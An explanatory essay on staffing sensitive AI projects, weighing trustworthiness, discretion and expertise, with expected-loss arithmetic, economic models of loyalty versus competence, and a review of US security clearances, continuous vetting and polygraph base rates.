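# Trust and expertise in staffing sensitive AI projects

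## Values, discretion and competence: what sensitive AI projects need from staff

A sensitive artificial intelligence (AI) project is one in which a leak, theft, sabotage or a serious mistake by staff could do great harm. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run the best-known ones, because they train the most capable models. Governments run others. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models for dangerous abilities. All need people who share the purpose of the work, keep its secrets and do it well. Few people are strong in all three respects, so an employer that checks more strictly for trust usually has fewer experts to choose from.

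### What there is to protect

The most obvious thing to guard is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it without asking its makers. But because weights are stored as files, an organisation can at least keep them on a few servers and off staff laptops.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief with enough chips and engineers can use a stolen method in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Some methods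 are also short enough to say aloud. Experts whom RAND consulted thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Testing AI models produces sensitive information. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, staff have to try using it for that, sometimes with its safeguards off, and they end up with a record of what worked. A government evaluator may also see unreleased models from several competing companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists "secure evaluation infrastructure" as a research priority, so testers may not have it yet.

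The RAND team extended a framework that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues built in 2024 for model weights, and listed 44 ways an attacker might get at research secrets. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. They worried most about human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, or getting an employee to talk. They also thought that former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems gave even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 a way in. These are the judgements of a small panel and don't measure how often such thefts happen. Still, the panel overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security is important, while it split over costly physical defences such as soundproof rooms.

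### Three qualities, and people who have only two

Mission trustworthiness is the likelihood that a person will act for the project's stated purpose even when pay, pressure or ambition gives them a reason not to. Discretion is the habit of sharing confidential information only with people authorised to have it. Expertise is skill and experience in the work, whether or not the person is committed to its purpose.

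Values, discretion and competence don't always go together. To earn a bonus tied to the launch date, a brilliant engineer who never gossips might still pass a model that should have failed its safety test. That engineer is competent and discreet but lacks mission trustworthiness.

A researcher may care deeply about the project and do superb work for it but lack discretion, and explain a new training method over dinner to an old friend from graduate school. Good intentions don't prevent such leaks, and someone who is discreet in conversation can still leak information through carelessness at a computer. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) counts both passing a client database to a competitor and attaching the wrong document to an email as unauthorised disclosure.

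A recruit can be loyal and discreet but lack expertise. Such a person could expose the model weights as badly as a spy would, by setting the wrong permissions on the server that holds them and so letting anyone on the office network copy the weights.

Employers struggle because they need all three qualities in the same person. If one applicant in ten meets the standard for each quality, and the three are unrelated, only one in a thousand meets all three. The qualities are probably somewhat correlated, since people who care about a problem sometimes train themselves to work on it, and that would make the pool larger. But the correlation would have to be strong to give employers plenty of candidates.

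### Loyalty to an employer, a country or a purpose

Calling an employee "loyal" is incomplete without saying what they are loyal to. The same person can feel loyal to their employer, to a purpose such as AI safety, and to their country, and these loyalties can conflict. If an employee finds out that managers have hidden a failed safety test, loyalty to the employer suggests keeping quiet, or at most complaining internally. Loyalty to AI safety may suggest telling a regulator or the press. Loyalty to the country could favour telling the government while making sure that no foreign state hears of it.

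This matters because the usual checks look for different things:

- A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may have access to classified information. It is largely concerned with whether someone might betray the state, or might come under pressure to do so.
- A company's insider-threat programme looks for harm to the company. The general definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, speaks of a person who uses access or understanding of an organisation to harm that organisation. Betraying American secrets to foreign nations appears separately, as one kind of espionage.
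- An interview about a candidate's views on AI risk is an attempt to test loyalty to a purpose.

A patriot with a spotless work record would easily pass the clearance and the company's programme, even with no interest in whether AI is safe. Someone who reports to a foreign intelligence service can still talk with real feeling about AI risk. An employer who adopts a vetting system from elsewhere therefore also adopts, perhaps without noticing, its assumptions about whom staff should be loyal to.

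### Insiders who mean harm, who face pressure, or who are careless

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, whether intentionally, under pressure or through carelessness. Until May 2023, NPSA defined an insider more narrowly, as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Its current definition covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. NPSA removed intent from the definition because research showed that unintentional acts also cause harm.

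The familiar insider threat is someone who means harm. CISA describes insiders who want personal gain, or who want to "get even" after a dismissal or a missed promotion or bonus. IAEA (2020), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to insider threats at nuclear sites, lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives. Ideology matters for hiring because a person may do damage out of devotion to a cause. An employer who selects for strong conviction may therefore still face sabotage or leaks if that conviction and the project's purpose diverge.

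Coercion differs from the rest of that list because a blackmailed employee may want neither gain nor revenge, and may believe in the project completely. CISA's page attributes intentional threats to personal gain or grievance, and neither obviously covers such a person. The nuclear guide does name blackmail, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extortion as a route to AI research secrets. People are usually open to pressure because of their circumstances, such as a debt or a threatened relative, which questions about values won't reveal.

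CISA describes two kinds of careless insider. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door or putting off a security update. Accidental insiders make honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address. The nuclear guide adds the "unwitting" insider, who doesn't know that an adversary is exploiting them, for instance through a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Such tricks may be getting better. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when CISA revised its guide for employers in September 2026, it added material on AI as a tool for manipulation and deception.

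If an employer could measure mission trustworthiness perfectly and hired only on that basis, it would keep out most people who mean harm. But it would do little about blackmail and nothing about mistakes such as a mistyped address. Deterrence does not prevent accidents either, although according to the nuclear guide, insiders who work by stealth will usually give up if they are likely to be identified.

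### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) was an early attempt to write down what all this requires of an AI project. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the document in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like, and colleagues published it with light edits in May 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work that humans can. Alignment, a word he uses throughout, means getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

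Yudkowsky gave each dimension grades, from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and added an "excellent" grade for three of the six: command, operational security and resources. The "adequate" grade is the one he cared about:

| Dimension | What "adequate" requires |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Every member of the governing board understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if it suddenly tries to publish the AI. |
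| Research closure | Everyone on the project understands and agrees with secrecy. Information stays in a silo unless everyone needs it. |
| Strong operational security | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without a special effort. All members undergo screening like that for a government clearance. The code runs on machines with no outside connection, and cleared guards stand in the server room. |
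| Common good commitment | Staff and leaders have an explicit long-run commitment to something like what humanity would want on fuller reflection. In the short run they put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own good ideas. |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead has shown an ability to invent deep new safety measures and has almost unlimited authority. Everyone expects the task to be terribly hard. |
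| Resources | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else. |

The table includes all three staff qualities. Closure requires discretion, common good commitment is another name for mission trustworthiness, and alignment mindset is a rare form of expertise. Yudkowsky also held that a project is only as good as its weakest part. If an organisation that screens its employees merges with one that only requires confidentiality agreements, the merged organisation has some unscreened staff, and its grade falls to "improving".

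He thought the dimensions could conflict, as country and purpose do. "Excellent" operational security would mean military-grade protection, and he doubted that anyone should try for it, because an organisation able to deploy such force would be unlikely to offer trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good. He was even more pessimistic about expertise. He argued that people with only ordinary caution cannot recognise someone who thinks a level deeper, so a project that lacks alignment mindset has no reliable way to hire for it. He thought a project would in practice have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible alternative. He wanted to look for more such people among brilliant young computer security researchers as well as in machine learning.

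His strict standards rest on a forecast that a project will spend at least a year holding code that could destroy the world if it leaked, before anyone can safely use it to prevent such destruction. Someone who thinks this unlikely can accept the six headings and set the bar much lower. The grades are also his own judgement, with no data behind them, and it is a little awkward that he finds the scarcest quality mainly in himself and a couple of acquaintances. A commenter on the post pointed out a practical gap as well, which is that researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a rival, however tight the security was while they stayed. The RAND team's list of attack routes, published nine years after he wrote, includes former employees as a threat specific to research secrets.

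### Looking for people both skilled and committed

Yudkowsky was describing an ideal, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on global catastrophic risks, had a job to fill. In February 2018 it began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the groups it supported. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, wrote in 2019 that the search had so far failed. Their post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can.

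Their explanation is mostly about the labour market. Senior security professionals told them that it was a "seller's market". Good candidates could manage large teams at big technology companies for six- or seven-figure pay, whereas this job was odd, hard to classify and unlikely to impress a later employer. Two other reasons have more to do with trust. The funder was especially cautious because the new hire would probably learn sensitive information and know where people's systems were weak. Its staff also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, which is a milder form of Yudkowsky's hiring problem.

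Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people who already cared about catastrophic risk learn security, preferably in a top industry team or at an agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, and then move to sensitive AI projects. They would find these unusual jobs attractive for their own sake. They might also think harder about attacks by states, and once hired could act as trusted advisers on later hires. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at the time at about 3 to 15 people. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would pass 75. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later took up the idea in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

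The proposal has two weak points, and the post is fairly open about both. First, commitment to the cause doesn't shorten the training, which the authors expected to be very challenging, and they did not know how many of those who tried would succeed. Second, commitment would not be enough on its own, because they also asked for a technical background, "discretion" and comfort with long periods of confidential work.

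The claim that committed people might be especially helpful applies to hires of similar experience and talent. When skill is equal, it's hard to see why anyone would object to preferring the person who shares the project's aim. But employers seldom choose between equally skilled applicants. One applicant may have spent ten years defending large networks against state hackers, but have no particular interest in AI risk and two better-paid offers. Another may have cared about AI safety since university and always kept confidences, but have finished a first security course only last spring. The employer then has to decide whether the more able or the more trusted candidate should guard the weights.

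## How to weigh the risk of betrayal against the risk of error

An employer torn between the able specialist and the trusted beginner can compare them by estimating what each is likely to cost. Let p be the chance that a hire commits a serious breach in a given year, for example by selling the weights, and let D be the damage a breach would do. Let e be the chance that the same person makes a serious mistake in that year, and L the damage from the mistake. The hire's expected loss, meaning the average yearly loss over many such hires, is then:

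pD + eL

### A specialist and a trusted novice

Take some invented numbers. A specialist has a 1% chance of a breach and a 2% chance of a serious error. A trusted novice has only a 0.2% chance of a breach, but a 6% chance of a serious error. Their expected losses are:

- Specialist: 0.01D + 0.02L
- Novice: 0.002D + 0.06L

The specialist carries 0.8 percentage points more breach risk than the novice, who carries 4 points more error risk. If a breach does damage D and a mistake does damage L, the two hires have equal expected losses when 0.008D = 0.04L, or D = 5L. The novice is therefore the safer hire if a breach would do more than five times the damage of a mistake. At twenty times the damage, the expected loss is 0.22L for the specialist and 0.10L for the novice. If the two kinds of damage are equal, the expected losses are 0.03L and 0.062L, so the specialist is about twice as safe. To use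 this comparison, the employer needs to judge how many times worse a breach would be than a mistake, but doesn't have to put a price on either.

D can be far above 5L in an AI project, though it isn't always. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible value of model weights in the billions and warns that one compromised insider could take years of research within minutes. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

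The ratio of D to L depends on the job. Where a wrong server setting could expose the weights, a mistake could do about as much damage as a betrayal, so D and L are about equal and the specialist is the better choice. A researcher who tunes training code might waste a week of computing by mistake, but could steal methods worth far more. The case for the trusted novice is therefore strongest where access is valuable and mistakes do little damage, which probably doesn't describe guarding the weights.

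The formula also leaves a lot out. It counts only losses, although projects hire people for the good work they do. It treats the novice as someone who never learns, and it ignores colleagues who catch errors before they do harm. Each of these moves the break-even point:

| Change to the example | Novice is safer if D is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5L |
| The specialist's better work is worth an extra 0.04L a year | 10L |
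| The novice learns, and the error rate falls from 6% to 4% | 2.5L |
| Colleagues catch half of everyone's serious errors in time | 2.5L |
| Security controls stop half of everyone's breaches | 10L |
| The novice's true chance of a breach is 0.6%, not 0.2% | 10L |

The last row is the most worrying. An employer can get some idea of e from work tests and references. But serious breaches are so rare that no employer can learn from its own experience whether an applicant's risk is 1% or 0.2%. For the same reason, most people flagged by a spy screen are innocent. If the two applicants are equally trustworthy, the novice is the worse hire no matter how large D is.

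The value of p also depends on the role, not only on the applicant. It tends to rise with D because adversaries put more effort into people who can reach something valuable. *AI Security Priorities* describes states that recruit insiders, and remote applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get technical jobs. Junior staff can pose a risk too. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden tampering with AI models, cites press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering its code.

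### What a filter costs in skill

Vetting changes who is left to hire. Suppose the skill of applicants follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread (about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average). The expected skill of the best of n applicants is:

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at skill level x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other applicants fall below that level. For more than a handful of applicants, the integral requires a computer. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives 2.51 for the best of 100 and 1.87 for the best of 20. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the best and worst of 100. By symmetry, the best is expected to be half of that above the average, or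 about 2.51, which matches Gwern's figure.

If a filter unrelated to skill cuts 100 applicants to 20, the expected skill of the best available applicant falls from about 2.5 to 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, a drop of about ten points on a scale like that of an IQ test. The filter also has a four in five chance of removing the most skilled applicant.

The same filter lowers the skill of the best available candidate more when the pool is small. Cutting ten applicants to two lowers the expected skill of the best one from 1.54 to 0.56, nearly a full standard deviation. An employer looking for someone who has defended large networks against state hackers probably has a pool closer to this size. The loss is also larger when hiring a team. If a project hires five people, the average skill of the top five falls from about 2.0 to 1.2 when the filter leaves 20 of 100 applicants.

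A filter lowers p and raises e in the formula. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much skill affects error rates in the job, an effect researchers have measured in other fields.

The loss of skill from filtering for trust depends on how the filter's scores correlate with skill. Suppose the filter keeps the fifth of applicants with the highest trust scores, and these scores have a correlation of 0.3 with skill. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The remaining applicants are then about 0.4 standard deviations more skilled than the average applicant, and the best of them is expected to be about 2.2 standard deviations above that average, which recovers roughly half the loss. With a correlation of −0.3, the expected best is only about 1.4 standard deviations above average. A filter on foreign ties could have this effect if the most skilled applicants have studied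 and worked in several countries. A link between skill and real trustworthiness doesn't help if the filter measures something else.

Even when two traits are fairly strongly correlated, the same person is rarely best at both. In Gwern's simulations, with a correlation of 0.25, the top scorer among 20 people on one trait has an 11% chance of also being top on the other. Among 100 people, the correlation would have to be about 0.91 for that chance to reach 50%. Gwern warns against selection methods that stress being top on several traits, since the best all-rounder may be top on none of them. For vetting, this seems to favour setting a minimum standard of trustworthiness and then choosing by skill, rather than looking for the most loyal person available.

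### How risk grows with headcount

A project has many staff, and one thief among them may be enough. If n people have access and each has an independent chance p of a serious breach, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a breach, which would make for a very trustworthy workforce, 1,000 people give a 63% chance of at least one breach, and 50 people give about 5%. To get the same 5% with all 1,000 people, the employer would need vetting that cut each person's risk to 0.005%, a twentieth of the original. Nobody knows how to do that, whereas removing people from an access list is fairly easy. *AI Security Priorities* points out that RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights made reducing the number of authorised staff a priority.

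The calculation assumes that people's decisions to betray are independent, which may not be true. If one grievance spreads through a team, or one intelligence service recruits several friends, breaches cluster. The chance of at least one breach is then lower than the formula gives for the same p, but each episode may be worse.

Mistakes add up in the same way. If each of the remaining 50 people has a 2% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is 64%, about the same as the chance of a breach with 1,000 people at 0.1%. A small group also has fewer people to notice a colleague's mistakes. An employer that restricts access therefore has more reason to care about the skill of the people who still have it.

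### Why a fearful ruler picks mediocre aides

The formula takes p and e as given. Economists have tried to explain what determines them, including why more able people might be less loyal.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, modelled a ruler who fears treason by a close aide. An enemy tries to win the aide over, and the aide has to judge whether the plot would succeed. A competent aide can tell strong plotters from weak ones, and so knows when treason would be worthwhile. A mediocre aide can't, and does better to stay loyal because the ruler kills traitors who fail. The ruler can't easily buy loyalty, since a promised reward is worth nothing if the ruler falls. Rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty, and weak rulers do so most. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", good for a rough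 idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates.

In this model, the probability of betrayal, p, rises with competence, and the ruler's loss from betrayal, D, is total. The damage from bad government, L, falls largely on other people. A ruler who counts only personal losses will therefore treat D as far larger than L and always choose a loyal but mediocre candidate over an expert, even when the expert would be better for the country.

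Some of this carries over to an AI project. Skill helps a thief, since an experienced engineer knows which files matter and how the monitoring works. But two of the assumptions mostly fail. A company will usually still exist a month after its weights leak, so it can keep its promises of salaries and shares. And the penalty for a failed theft is much milder than death, and someone who gets abroad in time may face none, so less able staff have less reason to hesitate. The question of whose losses count may matter more. Managers who would take the blame for a leak, but not for a safety error that harms the public, have the same incentive as the ruler to prefer people loyal to them.

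Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, modelled the same choice with a different mechanism. A subordinate does a job such as running the economy and also chooses, in each period, how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival. Able subordinates have less to lose if the ruler falls because they have better prospects elsewhere. This seems closer to the AI industry, where skilled people have plenty of other offers. Still, people with a good outside offer usually resign rather than steal, and well-paid people with other options are probably harder to bribe.

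### When a shared mission can replace bonus pay

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models what an employer gains from staff who care about the mission. The model does not include ability. A worker chooses how hard to try, and effort sets the chance that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe effort, so it can only pay a bonus for success. If b is the bonus and θ (theta) is how much the worker personally values success, the worker's effort equals b + θ, so commitment is a perfect substitute for bonus pay.

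Suppose success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, apart from any pay, and the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere. The employer's best bonus for success is then (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is greater than π. If π is 0.6 and the worker cares only about money, so that θ is zero, the bonus is 0.3 and the project succeeds 30% of the time. If θ is 0.2 instead, the bonus falls to 0.2 and the success rate rises to 40%.

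When a worker has a good outside offer, the employer has to match it, and the value of that offer alone determines effort. A committed worker then no longer works harder than anyone else, but still accepts a bonus smaller by exactly θ. Since strong AI engineers and security specialists usually have good offers, the model predicts that shared purpose will save an AI project money without making its staff more productive.

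Two of Besley and Ghatak's assumptions fit an AI project well. Employers find it hard to see how carefully someone checked a safety test, and no employee is rich enough to cover the damage from leaked weights. But the model also assumes that employers can see perfectly what each worker cares about, which fits badly because an applicant with bad intentions would hide it. The assumption that all workers are equally able also fits badly. It leaves out the choice between a specialist and a novice, so the model can't be used to justify hiring the less able person.

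Hiring staff who are committed to the mission does help with a narrower problem. Large bonuses can give staff a reason to act against the mission, as when an engineer passes an unsafe model to meet a launch date. If committed staff need smaller bonuses, that temptation shrinks. But committed staff also resist change. In a mission-driven organisation, a reform that raises the organisation's payoff (π) may still not be worth making if it lowers staff motivation (θ). Employees who joined an AI company for its caution would probably resist a decision to move faster, which would be harmful only if moving faster were a good idea.

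### When biased staff do better work

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that organisations often do better with staff who are biased in one direction than with staff who share the employer's aims exactly. In his model, officials decide whether a client gets some benefit, and the harder they work, the more accurate the decision. The employer wants accuracy, so it needs officials who will make the effort.

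How to weigh the risk of betrayal against the risk of error depends on whether the client wants accuracy too. Patients want heart surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about patients works hard to find out. Tax cheats would rather the inspector made a mistake, so an inspector who sympathised with them would have little reason to look closely, while a suspicious one works harder.

Complaints matter as well, because clients object to mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about mistakes in their favour. In the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, sympathetic officials are the better choice when:

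β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀) ≥ 0

β₁ is what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit. β₀ is what an undeserving client gains from being refused, and is negative for anyone who wants the benefit regardless. ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the chances that the employer corrects a wrong refusal and a wrong approval.

A safety tester who decides whether a new model may go on sale is in much the same position, with the product team as the client. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the team if the model is safe and 0.8 if it isn't, and managers correct 20% of all mistakes. The sum is then 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, so a tester who sympathises with the team will work harder. If the team's complaints lead managers to correct 60% of wrong refusals but still only 20% of wrong approvals, the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24, and a sceptical tester would be better for the project. These figures are invented, but product teams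 surely do complain more about delays than about lenient tests.

Prendergast's model fits testers less well in other respects. He treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but releasing a dangerous AI model is usually much worse than delaying a safe one. He also assumes that the employer wants the right answer, but a manager with a launch date to meet may not.

His last result is that if applicants know their own views and the employer doesn't, the job attracts both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, because both groups care what happens and the job lets them influence it. People with moderate views stay away unless the pay is high enough to attract them too, in which case the staff becomes a random sample of the workforce. A post with access to model weights could plausibly attract both those who most want to protect them and those who most want to take them,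 although the high salaries at AI companies also draw many people who just want a well-paid job.

Prendergast noted that this depends on people caring about results and not about their own part in them. A pacifist who cared only about results might join the army in wartime, expecting to kill fewer people than whoever would otherwise have enlisted, but few pacifists do. Some people who fear advanced AI likewise refuse to work on it, so an AI project may get fewer committed applicants than the model predicts.

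## How government security clearances work and what they miss

A security clearance is meant to lower p, the chance that a hire commits a serious breach. The American system is a good test of how far vetting can do that, because the US government publishes its clearance rules and waiting times, and researchers have studied both the lie detector and the Americans who spied while holding clearances.

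### From sponsor to decision

To get a US security clearance, a person needs a government agency, or a contractor with classified work, to sponsor them for a post that requires one. With narrow exceptions, they must also be a US citizen. An engineer who guards a company's model weights can't get a clearance just for that work, because the weights are commercial property and not classified information.

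The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, arrests, drug use and debts. Investigators then check records and, for the higher clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. Most of these investigators work for or under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). They look more deeply when the post carries more risk. Under a reform programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, the government is replacing five tiers of investigation with three, for low, moderate and high risk. Secret clearances belong to the moderate tier and Top Secret clearances to the high one. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, the FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards in April 2026.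 The others have until September 2027.

An official called an adjudicator then makes the decision, using the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issues these rules as Security Executive Agent, and some AI companies also borrow them. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. The adjudicator must weigh everything known about the "whole person", good and bad. A theft at 17 counts for less than one last year, and the adjudicator also considers why the person did it and whether it is likely to happen again.

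When a machine-learning engineer has a brother who works at a university abroad, the tie counts against the engineer if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. The adjudicator must consider whether that country is known to target Americans for secrets. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States can outweigh the concern. The adjudicator may also approve the engineer with a warning, or with a formal exception if the agency can manage the risk. Deliberately leaving the brother off the form is a serious concern in itself.

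SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The government therefore accepts many false positives (trustworthy people wrongly flagged) to let fewer traitors through. SEAD 4 also states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." A clearance thus means that investigators looked for reasons to refuse someone and found none that the adjudicator thought serious enough.

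Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally entitles a rejected applicant to written reasons, a chance to reply, request a review and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel with a majority from outside the security field. SEAD 4 creates no right to go to court. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance in 1954 after an earlier kind of hearing.

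### Waiting times and the backlog

In September 2026 DCSA gave contractors its latest average waits, in days, which ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

A contractor who hires an engineer for Top Secret work in January can therefore expect an answer around the end of August. At both levels the decision takes longer than the investigation.

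Figures for the whole government look better. The Performance Accountability Council projected that cases would take an average of 146 days for high-risk posts and 82 for moderate-risk ones in the spring quarter of 2026, against targets of 75 and 40. But those averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they also include very many military recruits, so they are of little use to a contractor. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned of significant reliability problems in the data that Congress and others use to oversee the system.

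DCSA's backlog fell from 725,000 pending cases in April 2018 to just over 290,000 in September 2024, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026). By January 2026 it was down to about 100,000, which *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), DCSA's testimony to Congress, called an all-time low. It has since risen. For the spring quarter, the Performance Accountability Council's main report shows 121,000 pending cases, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000, a discrepancy that rather supports the auditors' complaint.

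About 80% of people start work after only a preliminary decision, according to the council's incomplete figures. That decision rests on a clean form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative record checks. In the spring of 2026 it took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. Agencies get staff sooner this way, but some people start before their checks are finished.

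Employers that can't use that shortcut lose skilled applicants to the delay. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) describes the queue at the US cybersecurity agency, which was trying to rebuild its staff after cuts the year before. The accountability council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting. Those most likely to give up are probably the people with good offers elsewhere, so a slow check can weaken the applicant pool even if it never rejects anyone.

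DCSA hopes AI will speed up clearances. In June 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an official who wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The "months to hours" claim applies only to parts of the process. A contractor's case now spends more time with the adjudicator than with the investigator, so faster record checks would not shorten the longest part of the wait unless AI also helps adjudicators decide. Software already approves simple cases at 39 of a targeted 68 agencies.

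### Continuous vetting after the clearance

Until recently the government re-examined cleared staff every five years or so, so gambling debts that someone ran up a month after a review might go unnoticed for years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting. Automated checks search criminal, financial and other records and flag an arrest or a sudden debt for security staff to review.

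Finding problems sooner helps, but people still have to review the alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter. Reviewers took 13 days on average and rated 92% of the alerts low risk and 2%, or roughly 10,000, high risk.

Contractors complain that unresolved alerts stop employees from moving to new projects. Meanwhile, ClearanceJobs noted that some people with open cases remain in trusted positions. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on the same kind of problem at the US immigration service. The department disputes the report, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees held national security posts for years without proper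 vetting. The accountability council rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

### Britain's lighter check for AI testers

Britain's nearest equivalent to a Top Secret clearance is Developed Vetting. It combines checks of police, credit and security service records with a long and very personal interview, and investigators also speak to referees. The AI Security Institute has asked much less of most recruits. In its job advertisements, it has required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, and has strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check. It has asked for higher clearance only for some roles. The institute has to recruit from the same small group of researchers as those companies do, and Developed Vetting for everyone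 would shut out many who grew up abroad, though the lighter checks may look lax given what its staff see.

### Why a lie detector mostly flags loyal people

Some US agencies add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while the applicant answers questions. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, used the test to screen thousands of staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether this screening made sense.

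The council's committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The share of spies, one in a thousand, is the base rate. Suppose the test is more accurate than the evidence justifies. The examiners can still choose how suspicious a reading has to be before someone fails:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

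At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only eight of them are spies. The test is wrong about only 16% of loyal employees, but there are 9,990 loyal employees, so enough of them fail to make the eight spies hard to pick out. The strict setting fails few loyal people but also misses most of the spies, who keep their jobs.

The same arithmetic works for any screen. Let b be the base rate, s the share of spies whom the test catches, and f the share of loyal people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who really are spies is then:

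sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With b at 0.001, s at 0.8 and f at 0.16, about 0.5% of those who fail the test are spies, or one in 200. If one employee in ten were a spy, that share would be about 36%. For half of those who failed to be spies at the real base rate, the test could flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal people, an error rate of 0.08% instead of 16%.

Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the one in this example, which has an assumed accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies. If test scores follow bell curves, a polygraph with an index of 0.86 would have to flag about a quarter of the loyal staff to catch eight of the ten spies. Nearly all of those studies also used questions about one specific recent event, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer ("Did you ever reveal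 classified information to an unauthorized person?"), and the Council's committee thought they would almost certainly produce less accurate results.

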